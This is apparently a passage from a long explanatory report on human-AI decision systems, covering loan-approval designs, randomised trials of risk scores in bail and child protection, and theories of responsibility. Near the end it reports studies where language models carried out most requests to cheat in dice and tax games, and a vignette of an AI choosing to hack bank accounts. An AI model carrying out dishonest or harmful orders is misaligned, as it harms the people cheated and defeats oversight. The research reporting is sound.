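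Amin and his co-authors conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But the AI in their model can gather only the clues it has access to, so automation may never become the best choice if important facts come out only when the officer phones the applicant. The researchers suggest training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. They haven't measured the overlap between what people and AI know in any real workplace, so their thresholds show what matters but aren't numbers a bank could apply.

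### Choosing a design

Selective automation suits cases where the model is reliably confident and people add little. It also takes the least staff time. At four minutes per file, officers would need 67 hours to read all 1,000 applications and 92 hours to run the tree with a tie-break rate of 38%. They would need 30 hours if software left them 455 applications, the same share that GPT-4o left to people in the fact-checking estimate.

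The tree is a better choice where people and the AI are about equally accurate, they make different mistakes, and errors are serious enough to justify a second reader. It works less well for the bank's most uncertain applications, such as the café owner's. The model judges these correctly only 55% of the time, little better than chance, while officers are right 66% of the time. If all mistakes were independent, officers would reach 68% with the tree and 73% with a majority vote of three officers, because another officer is more accurate than the model on these applications.

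Learning to defer needs far more data than the other designs, so it suits organisations with many past decisions, known outcomes and stable staff. Advice still makes sense where a person has to make every decision, there is no time for a second reader, and the AI has information that the person lacks. If the person is usually better than the AI, they should probably reach their own judgement before seeing its advice.

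An organisation can also combine designs. The MASAI trial similarly assigned one radiologist to most mammograms and two to the riskiest tenth. The bank could automate decisions on the clearest applications, give the ordinary ones to one officer and have several officers judge the hardest.

### What accuracy leaves out

Applicants may want a person to consider their case even if software would make fewer mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested designs without automation partly because a society may prefer people to make the final decisions. In their experiment, leaving those decisions to people lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, or 26 more wrong answers in 1,000. Some organisations might reasonably accept the extra errors in decisions about benefits or parole, but not in sorting spam.

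The tree guarantees that at least one person supports every decision, but that person may not be the one the applicant met. If the first officer wants to approve the electrician and the second agrees with the model, the first may have to explain a refusal she thinks is wrong. An organisation that uses the tree should decide in advance who explains the result and who hears an appeal.

The design that is most accurate today may weaken the skills it depends on. Under selective automation, officers see few straightforward applications, so they get less practice in recognising a normal one. Suppose this lowers their accuracy on applicants like the café owner from 66% to 54%. The software is right 55% of the time, so the rule would now automate those applications too, even though automation caused the decline in the officers' accuracy.

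Berger and colleagues argue that the tree may protect people's skills because they keep making their own judgements, but a reanalysis of old data can't test this. The bank could give its officers 50 of the automated applications each week for practice. If the officers' decisions were final, and they were right 79% of the time compared with the software's 86%, the bank would make three or four more mistakes a week. If the software's decisions were final, the practice would take only the officers' time, and the bank could use their answers to check whether V(x) was falling.

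## How can an organisation tell whether the system changed outcomes?

To find out whether an AI system changed outcomes, an organisation has to compare its results with what would have happened without the system. The figures it usually gets first, such as the model's accuracy and how often staff agree with the model, don't provide that comparison.

### Four quantities

Suppose the hypothetical bank has shown its officers the model's recommendations for a year. It could measure four things to find out whether the recommendations helped.

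| Quantity | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the model right? |
| Agreement | How often do officers decide as the model recommends? |
| Change in decisions | How many applicants got a different answer because the officer saw the recommendation? |
| Change in outcomes | How many more good loans, and how many fewer bad ones, did the bank make? |

A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. An accurate model has no influence if officers ignore it or would have decided the same way anyway. A model can also change many decisions without improving outcomes, for example if the new decisions are no better than the old ones.

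Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, distinguishes three questions that researchers have asked about risk scores in criminal courts: how well the scores predict, how they compare with human predictions, and how they affect judges' decisions. Dyevre concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Why agreement misleads

If the bank's dashboard shows that officers agree with the model in 95 of 100 cases, the model's influence could still be large or tiny. It changed at least 35 decisions if the officers would have agreed in 60 cases without seeing the recommendation, but it may have changed only two if they would have agreed in 93.

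These are minimums, because a recommendation can also put an officer off a decision she would have made alone. Let a₀ be the share of cases in which officers would agree without seeing the recommendation and a₁ the share in which they agree after seeing it. For yes-or-no decisions, and with both shares above one half, the share of decisions that changed lies between

|a₁ − a₀| and 2 − a₀ − a₁.

That gives 35 to 45 changed decisions in the first example and 2 to 12 in the second. The true number is probably near the lower end of each range, since few officers are likely to reject a recommendation because the model made it.

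### Outcomes that nobody observes

Outcomes are harder to measure because of selective labels, which means that the bank can't count the creditworthy applicants it refused. Looking only at the loans it made can give the wrong answer. Here are invented results for two random groups of 1,000 applicants.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 560 | 530 |
| Loans not repaid | 40 | 36 |
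| Share of loans not repaid | 6.7% | 6.4% |

The share of bad loans fell, but that doesn't show the model was a success, because the bank also made 30 fewer good loans. If a bad loan loses 7.3 times what a good one earns, as the bank's 12% cut-off implies, avoiding four bad loans saved slightly less than the 30 good loans would have earned.

The table also shows how random groups help with selective labels. Chance aside, both groups contain the same number of people who would repay, so if 30 fewer of them got loans when officers saw the recommendation, the officers must have refused 30 more. The bank still doesn't know how many creditworthy people it refused in total, but it knows how much showing the recommendation changed that number. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that a randomised comparison can measure the difference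 in mistakes between the groups, though not the total in either.

A lender could get more direct evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If those applicants had a 14% risk, each loan would cost this bank, on average, 0.16 times the profit on a good loan, which seems a fair price for the information. A similar experiment would be harder to justify in a court or a child-protection agency, where a wrong decision can do people serious harm.

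When an experiment isn't possible, existing differences between decision-makers can help. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that several research teams, including Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), have made use of cases sometimes being assigned more or less at random to lenient and strict judges.

The same idea works at the bank if applications go to whichever officer is free. Suppose a lenient officer approves 800 of her 1,000 applicants and a strict one approves 600 of his. The bank knows which of the lenient officer's 800 borrowers repaid, so it can remove the 200 that the model rates as riskiest and compare the remaining 600 with the strict officer's 600. If 30 of the model's 600 failed to repay and 45 of the strict officer's did, the model was better than the strict officer at choosing the additional 200 applicants to refuse.

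This comparison assumes that both officers receive similar applicants and that the strict officer mostly approves people the lenient one would also approve. It provides no information about the 200 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. It also tests whether the model selects better than an officer, not whether officers decide better when they see its recommendations.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

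Dane County, Wisconsin, directly tested whether a pretrial risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, changed outcomes. At a first hearing after an arrest, a judge chooses between a *signature bond*, which requires only a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail. The assessment uses the person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

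*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in order and nobody else knew which came next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

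Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 early cases, about 40% of the total. Their counts give these results.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

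The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when shown the score and in 69.9% without it, so the agreement rate alone does not show how much the score influenced decisions. The 5.6-point difference means the score changed at least one decision in 18. The total amount of cash bail hardly changed, because the judge became more lenient towards people with a favourable recommendation and stricter towards the others. A court that monitored only the total would have concluded that the score had no influence.

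The changes didn't make the decisions detectably better. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would have committed none if released on a signature bond. In the version published in 2025, they found no significant change in either. Even the best rule they found for choosing when to show the score would have reduced mistakes by only about one percentage point.

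The researchers also estimated what would happen if the score decided alone, although the trial had no such group. Nobody knows how defendants would have behaved on a signature bond in cases where the score recommended one but the judge imposed cash bail. The researchers therefore calculated the result under the best and worst possibilities, which gives a range instead of a single figure. Even at the favourable end of the range, decisions based on the score alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The same was true of decisions by Llama 3, a language model, when it received the same information as the score.

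These results come from interim data and, as Grimon and Mills point out in a later study, from only one judge. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. Decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people whose score for new crime was 5 out of 6, 45% received signature bonds when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of people in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

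Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have done a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also have done little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave after one bail decision but not after another.

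If bail has so little effect, even an excellent score could hardly have helped. Suppose the score changed six decisions in 100, and only 5% of the people affected respond to bail. It could then change at most three outcomes in 1,000. With a new-crime rate of about 27%, a trial would need more than 300,000 cases in each group to detect that difference reliably, and Dane County had fewer than 5,000 in total. The county might learn more from testing something other than bail, such as reminders about court dates.

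The county ended randomisation four years before the final report. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. From then on, the county had no group without the score to compare these defendants with.

### Better outcomes without following the score

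In Dane County, decisions moved towards the score but outcomes stayed the same. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment in child protection, found almost the reverse. It studied teams of about five social workers who decide each morning which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult an algorithm that scored, from 1 to 20, each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The sample size was 4,681.

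The workers could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. The share of reports that led to an investigation didn't change, either overall or among children with high scores, so greater compliance with the algorithm can't explain the improvement.

The teams did choose different children to investigate. They investigated more of those who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Replacing one child with another doesn't change the overall investigation rate, and if the two children have similar scores, it doesn't change agreement with the algorithm either.

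To find the reason, Grimon and Mills examined the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. Teams with the tool seemed to pay more attention to information that complemented the score, such as family structure and recent changes in the home. The benefits were also concentrated in complex cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new report added.

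A child with a high score may also benefit less from a visit than a child with a lower score. For example, a child with a score of 18 might have a family that already gets plenty of support, so a visit would lower the chance of injury only from 10% to 9%. Another child might have a score of 6, but a violent relative has just moved in, and a visit would lower the chance from 5% to 1%. A team with time for one visit should choose the second child, although it would have to visit the first if it followed the scores strictly. Grimon and Mills think the workers may have considered how much a visit would help, which the algorithm wasn't designed to predict.

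The effect on injuries is better established than the reason for it, because the researchers randomised access to the tool but not what workers paid attention to. Their estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone rests on modelling, because the algorithm didn't make decisions alone for any group of families. They also found smaller gaps in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups, but the reductions weren't statistically significant.

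The experiment is a good argument against using compliance as a target. If managers had required an investigation for every high score, they might have removed the judgement that produced the improvement. In Grimon and Mills's model, a mandatory threshold would probably have made results worse.

### Randomising cases, staff or offices

Both trials randomised cases, so the same people worked with and without the score. This gives a large sample and stops differences between staff from distorting the comparison. The weakness of this design is *spillover*, where the treatment of one case affects another. An officer who sees 500 recommendations may learn that the model penalises recent missed payments, and apply this to files where the recommendation is hidden. Decisions in the two groups then become more alike, and the trial underestimates the model's influence.

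Limited resources can cause spillovers too. If the bank has a fixed amount to lend each week, an extra loan in one group may lead to a refusal in the other, which would make the difference look twice as large as it is.

Randomising officers avoids most of the learning problem, since each officer either has the recommendations or doesn't. But officers differ, and the bank has few of them. They also talk to each other, which the bank could avoid by randomising whole branches. The price is a much smaller effective sample, because applications at the same branch tend to resemble each other:

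effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the total number of applications, m is the number per branch, and ρ is the similarity of applications within a branch, from 0 to 1. With 12,000 applications across ten branches and a ρ of only 0.01, the bank would learn about as much as from 920 independent applications. Most banks of this size can probably only randomise by application, and they should check the results for spillovers. Imai and colleagues checked for spillovers in Dane County and found none, although their test may have been too weak to detect them.

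### Effects that change as staff get used to the system

Staff may also respond differently to the thousandth recommendation they receive than to the first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose four *estimands* (the exact quantities a study sets out to estimate). The following invented example shows how these differ, using the share of right decisions that four groups of officers make in week 12.

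| Officers' experience of the recommendations | Right decisions in week 12 |
|---|---|
| Never saw them | 80% |
| See them for the first time | 86% |
| Have seen them every week | 83% |
| Saw them for 11 weeks, then lost access | 76% |

- The *global effect* compares officers who always had the recommendations with those who never did: 83 − 80 = +3 points.
- The *immediate effect* is the benefit on first use: 86 − 80 = +6 points.
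- The *habituation effect* is the change that comes from repeated use: 83 − 86 = −3 points.
- The *skilling effect* compares officers who have lost access with those who never had it: 76 − 80 = −4 points.

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, and knowing both helps the bank decide what to do. Here the recommendations help at first, but officers then use them less well, perhaps because they stop checking them or start to ignore them. Refresher training might recover some of the lost benefit. If the immediate effect were negative and the habituation effect positive, officers would need practice before they used the model on real applicants.

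Randomising applications can overstate the system's benefit if officers who use recommendations become worse at working alone. An officer who sees recommendations on half her files might get 84.5% right when she sees one and 78% right when she doesn't. The trial would show a gain of 6.5 points, more than twice the 3 points the bank would gain by giving recommendations to every officer.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial, in which some staff always have the system, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. This provides a suitable comparison for each effect the trial is meant to estimate. The Polish colonoscopy study, by contrast, had no group that never got the software.

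The design needs a lot of people. Weekly changes over 12 weeks create 24 different schedules, each of which needs at least one officer. With only one officer per schedule, the estimates would be very noisy. Using fewer steps or pooling data with other banks would help. The method also assumes that the model stays the same throughout, which may be unrealistic if a vendor updates it every month.

### Measuring unused information

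A trial can show that officers with the model do no better than officers without it, but not what information they failed to use. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, measure this by working out how well an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker would do with the same information. This decision-maker knows how often every combination of facts leads to each outcome and always picks the best action.

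Let R(V) be the average payoff such a person would get from information V. The information gain of a new fact F, for someone who already knows the officers' decisions D, is

R(F and D) − R(D).

If the gain is large, the fact contains useful information that the officers' decisions don't reflect. If the gain is small, either the officers have already used the fact or it isn't very useful.

For example, the bank could give officers 1,000 old files whose outcomes it knows and ask them to predict which borrowers repaid. If 800 borrowers repaid, always answering "repaid" would be right 80% of the time. If the officers expect 800 borrowers to repay and 720 of them did, and expect 200 to default and 120 of them did, the officers are right in 840 cases, or 84%.

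The bank then checks whether the applicants' income was rising. Among the 200 whom officers expected to default, 50 had rising incomes, and 40 of those 50 repaid. A rational person would predict repayment for all 50, which corrects 40 mistakes and adds 10. If rising income wouldn't change any other predictions, accuracy increases from 84% to 87%, an information gain of 3 points. The bank can teach its officers to use rising income or display it more clearly.

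Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. A flickering face was the clue that people used least well and the AI used best. People used more of the information in that clue once they saw the AI's prediction, but they still used it much less well than the AI did. People can't learn from a number alone which part of the video to look at, so an explanation that pointed to the flicker might have helped more.

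An earlier framework from Guo's team shows how the same approach can measure reliance. It calculates how well a rational person could do by choosing between the human's answer and the AI's in each case, which sets an upper limit for the pair. If officers are right 80% of the time alone and 82% with the model, and the limit is 88%, they have gained a quarter of the possible improvement. V(x), a person's accuracy after seeing an estimate, would be 82% here and wouldn't show how much of the possible improvement they had gained.

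Real officers can't be expected to reach the limit, since nobody knows all the probabilities. The method also covers only recorded facts. If the electrician explains his illness on the phone and the officer doesn't write it down, the calculation can't show whether she used that information well.

### An assessment for the bank

The bank could combine these methods in one assessment.

1. **Fix the comparison.** Before the trial starts, the bank should choose its main measure, such as profit per 1,000 applicants, and ask the vendor not to change the model. It should run the model on every application and store the result, including when officers won't see it. Otherwise it can't calculate how often they would have agreed anyway.

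2. **Withhold the recommendation at random.** For 12 weeks, the software hides it on half of the applications, which gives about 6,000 in each group. The bank then compares approval rates separately for applicants the model would approve and those it would refuse, since opposite changes could cancel out in the total. This measures only the recommendation on the officer's screen. If the model also filters applications, the bank needs random audits of the ones it removes.

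3. **Record some judgements first.** On a random tenth of the files with a recommendation, the officer enters her own decision before she sees it. The bank can then see which decisions she changes, and in which direction. It shouldn't ask for this on every file, or the trial would no longer measure how officers normally work.

4. **Seed known errors.** The random comparison shows the model's average effect, but not how well officers cope when it fails. Tests with known errors can measure that, if the bank uses enough of them. If officers catch 12 of 30 errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%.

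5. **Follow outcomes for every applicant.** The bank should count good and bad loans per 1,000 applicants in each group, not just the share of loans that fail. Changes in approvals will show up within weeks, but changes in bad loans take much longer. To detect a fall from 40 to 36 bad loans per 1,000 applicants reliably, it would need about 36,000 applications in each group. That takes 72 weeks at 500 a week, plus the time for borrowers to miss payments. If the bank can't wait, it should treat early results on bad loans as provisional.

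6. **Keep a small comparison group.** After the trial, the bank could continue to hide the recommendation on a random 5% of applications, or 50 a week. If the model gets worse, the economy changes or officers become careless, the bank will still have something to compare its results with.

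## Who is responsible for a decision that a system helped to make?

Suppose the hypothetical bank refuses the electrician a loan and later finds that the refusal was a mistake, because he had missed the two payments while he was ill. The loan officer clicked "confirm" after four minutes with the file. The model had recommended refusal, its developers had given it no medical information, the risk committee had chosen the 12% cut-off, and a manager had set the four-minute target. If the electrician asks who is responsible, the answer depends on what he means by "responsible".

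*Causal responsibility* is how much someone's actions contributed to the result. *Moral responsibility* is whether someone deserves blame or praise for it. *Organisational responsibility* is the set of duties someone is accountable for because of their job. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call this role responsibility and warn that it can differ greatly from causal responsibility. One operator may lack the authority to do what her role requires. Another may have full authority to override a system but rarely change the result, because she has no independent information to check the system's output against.

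The officer has organisational responsibility for the refusal because she signed it. It is much less clear whether she also caused it or deserves blame for it.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

We usually blame people for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a learning machine causes harm, there can be nobody who meets these conditions. An ordinary machine does what its maker designed it to do, so we can blame the maker for a faulty design or the operator for misusing it. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to data, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

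Other philosophers deny that the gap exists or think it is much smaller. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), argues that robots don't act independently of people. Humans start, supervise and manage what robots do, so we should look for responsibility among those humans. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

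Matthias's argument also seems to make responsibility depend on too much foresight. The owner of an untrained dog can't predict whom it will bite, but we blame him for letting it run loose in a playground. Likewise, nobody at the bank could have predicted that the model would refuse this electrician, but they all should have known that it would refuse some good applicants and that it had no information about illness.

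A defender of the gap could reply that taking a risk isn't the same as causing a particular harm. If the bank tested its model carefully and offered an appeal, it may have taken a reasonable risk, and then nobody deserves blame for the refusal. But blameless harm also happens without AI, for example when a patient dies after a careful operation. To show a gap, Matthias would need a harm for which somebody should be to blame but nobody is. I doubt the bank's credit model could cause such a harm, because people chose its target, data and cut-off. An AI agent that chooses its own methods is a harder case, since its developers and users may not have considered the method that caused the harm.

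### Too many people to blame

The electrician's difficulty may be that too many people contributed. Political scientists call this the *problem of many hands*, a name Dennis Thompson gave it in 1980 when writing about public officials. At the bank, each person can say that somebody else was responsible, because the officer relied on the recommendation, the developers built what the bank had ordered, the committee relied on the developers' tests, and the manager relied on the committee.

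It is tempting to treat responsibility as a cake, so that everyone's slice shrinks as more people join in. Douer and Meyer describe an existing measure that works differently. It gives each person a causal responsibility of

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference.

Suppose three officers vote on the application and the majority wins. If they refuse it by two votes to one, either of the two who refused could have reversed the result alone, so N is 0 and each of them has a responsibility of 1. If all three refuse it, one other vote would have to change before any single vote could reverse the result, so N is 1 and each officer has a responsibility of 1/2. These three values add up to 1.5, so a group can share a decision without anyone's responsibility becoming negligible.

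Using the measure requires knowing exactly how the result depends on each action. That is easy for a vote but hard for a manager's time target, which may or may not have changed the officer's decision. Better records would help the bank find out who did what. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on work shared with AI, accepts this but points out that a record of contributions can't settle who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm. The bank's log might show that the committee set the cut-off at 12%, but not whether 12% was a reasonable choice.

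### When did the bank decide?

Even a complete log may not show when the bank made its decision. Laura Crompton raised this problem in *The decision-point-dilemma* (2021). AI advice can influence people in ways that neither they nor the designers intended, and it is then unclear when the decision was made and who made it.

The officer clicked "confirm" at 10.14, but she had seen the word "refuse" at 10.10 and read the whole file with it in mind. The decision was hers if she would have refused the loan anyway, but if she would have approved it without seeing that word, the outcome was arguably settled before she started reading. She may not know which is true, since people are poor judges of how much advice affects them, as the experiments on hiring and on product summaries found.

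The bank's randomised trial can show how often the recommendation changes decisions, but not whether it changed this one. If the recommendation causes 5% of refusals, the officer would probably have refused the electrician without it. The remaining uncertainty makes it difficult to blame her for this result, but it matters less for organisational responsibility, which the bank can assign before anyone sees the file.

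### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) approach the problem from the other end, by asking what a system needs so that people can be responsible for what it does. They set two conditions for *meaningful human control*:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
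- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and accepts their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The electrician's refusal fails the tracking condition because the model can't take account of his illness, which the bank's staff would treat as a reason to discount the missed payments. It may also fail the tracing condition, because the officer doesn't know how the model produces its estimate, and the developers may not know that officers have only four minutes to check it.

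These conditions don't require a person to sign every case. Software that approves small standard loans without an officer could meet both, if it uses the facts that matter and somebody who understands its limits has agreed to answer for it. An officer who signs 120 recommendations a day might meet neither. The conditions are therefore a better answer to Matthias than a rule requiring a human in the loop, because they make the organisation find a responsible person before it uses the system.

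An organisation could misuse tracing by naming a senior manager, sending her on a half-day course and claiming that every outcome traces back to her. To prevent this, the organisation could test her understanding, for example by asking her to predict which kinds of applicant the model will wrongly refuse.

### A measure of causal responsibility

Douer and Meyer start from the premise that meaningful control requires a person to have some causal responsibility, and they propose a way to measure it. Let Y be the system's output and Z the action finally taken. The person's responsibility is

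Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the system's output, and H(Z|Y) is what remains afterwards. Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person. The result is 1 if the action is independent of the system's output, and 0 if the output fully determines the action.

Suppose the model recommends approval for half of all applications, and the officer follows both kinds of recommendation equally often. She then also approves half, so H(Z) is exactly 1 bit. If she follows the model 95% of the time, her responsibility is

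−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29.

| How often she follows the model | Her causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon system that identifies targets and needs an operator's involvement before it fires. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the system is. If the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her responsibility falls below 20%, even though she makes the final decision every time. Her responsibility rises if she and the designers disagree strongly about which errors are worse, because she then has reason to trust the system less. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading.

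Their calculation ignores time, so it gives the same result whether the operator has to authorise an attack or only has the chance to stop it. This omission is serious for the bank, where some refusals go through because the two-hour veto period ends before anyone reads them.

The measure also can't distinguish good judgement from bad. Two officers who both follow the model 95% of the time get the same score, 0.29, even if they work very differently. One might study every file, reach her own view and usually find that the model is right. The other might confirm everything except one file in 20, which she picks at random so that her record looks independent. An officer who decides by tossing a coin gets the maximum score of 1, and one who always does the opposite of what the model recommends gets 0.

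These odd results arise because the formula measures how closely the action depends statistically on the output, not what would have happened without the system. The careful officer might have made every decision the same way without the model. The formula also describes an average over many cases, so it can't show who caused a particular refusal. Nor does it divide the system's share among the developers, the committee and the manager.

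### More responsibility, worse decisions

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how a system had classified it. The task was easy for half of the students and hard for the others. Each student worked with two systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly.

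| Student's task and system | Responsibility of an ideal user | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, weaker system | 87% | 85% |
| Easy task, better system | 47% | 60% |
| Hard task, weaker system | 69% | 77% |
| Hard task, better system | 12% | 46% |

In the last row, the students had almost four times as much responsibility as they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. They noticed that this system was the better one and rated their own contribution at only 2.5 out of 7, but they still overruled the system too often.

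A bank that required its officers to meet a minimum responsibility score would encourage this mistake. The score is more useful as a warning. If an officer's score is close to zero, the bank shouldn't present her signature as an independent check, and it should hesitate to blame her when the model is wrong.

### Whom do people blame?

Organisations sometimes blame a human operator for a failure that she could do little to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish called an operator in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame. A member of one of the Patriot missile crews in Iraq could easily have ended up in this position. Elish's idea is compatible with Matthias's, because people may blame whoever was closest to the failure even if nobody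 deserves it.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide responsibility within a pair. In four studies with 1,801 participants, they described a bank employee who handled loans with either an AI system or a colleague. In the scenario, an investigation found that the pair had made a mistake but did not show which of them was at fault. Some participants imagined being the employee, while others judged someone else. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the employee.

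| Mistake | Person judged | Paired with AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (Study 1) | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified client finances (Study 2) | Someone else | about 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers (Study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients couldn't afford (Study 3) | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination (Study 4) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| Discrimination (Study 4) | Oneself | 56 | 45 |

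In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to the employee when the employee was paired with an AI, even when they were judging themselves. This is probably because they saw the AI as less free to choose what it did. In Study 2, this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect, but the researchers didn't vary the perception directly or register their predictions in advance.

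Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split the reasonable answer, because the scenarios gave no evidence against either member. That is debatable when one member is software, since someone who thinks only people can be morally responsible should put the slider at 100. Participants also couldn't assign responsibility to the developers, the managers or the bank, so the studies don't show that people would blame the employee if they had those choices.

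Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people often blame an AI more than its user. Participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts, then rated the AI and its user separately from 0 to 100. The second study, with about 160 people, varied which choices the AI made and which the user made.

| Scenario | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
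|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

The two sets of results are consistent. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who works with an AI to one who works with a colleague. The employee who works with an AI can get more blame than the other employee but still no more than the AI. In both papers, people also gave more responsibility to whoever seemed freer to choose. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, while their view of the AI stayed the same. An internal inquiry that looks only at the officer and the model could therefore blame the officer for choices that other people made.

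Both papers measure what people say about invented cases, not who deserves blame or whom employers punish. The bank could learn more by comparing its inquiries into similar errors made with and without the model, and checking how often each group of inquiries covered the cut-off and the time target.

### Giving orders without spelling them out

A person who delegates a task to a machine can choose not to know exactly what it will do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

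| Method | Share of honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Rules: state which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Examples: choose honest or dishonest data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Goals: set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which could exaggerate the last figure, but the main pattern also held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported. The stakes were no more than 60 cents per person, so the percentages may not hold in a bank.

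The pattern is still a problem for Matthias's argument. A manager who tells an AI agent to raise the profit on each application may truthfully say that she never expected it to turn away applicants with foreign names. But she chose an instruction that let her avoid saying how the agent should do it. If she could have set limits and preferred not to, her ignorance does little to excuse her.

Köbis and colleagues also compared giving orders to people with giving them to language models. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and in the die game they asked it of machines no more often than of people. But across the die game and a similar game about paying tax, the models carried out about 60% to 95% of the requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, even though they earned money by complying. Adding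 an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, an organisation that replaces clerks with software loses some people who would have refused an improper order. It may need to add another check, such as having a second person approve the goals that managers set.

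### Answering for the system's decisions

Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers. Six were doctors, five worked in banking and five worked in what the researchers call management, a group that included restaurant staff with automated schedules and a recruiting director. The workers described how AI systems, which had three roles, had changed what they had to answer for.

| Role of the system | What the workers had to answer for | What they wanted |
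|---|---|---|
| *Assistant*: suggests or flags, and a doctor decides | Their own decision | Warnings about when the system is unreliable, and other possible answers |
| *Arbiter*: approves or refuses a loan | Explaining the decision to the customer | Reasons, changes that would alter the result, and a way to add missing facts |
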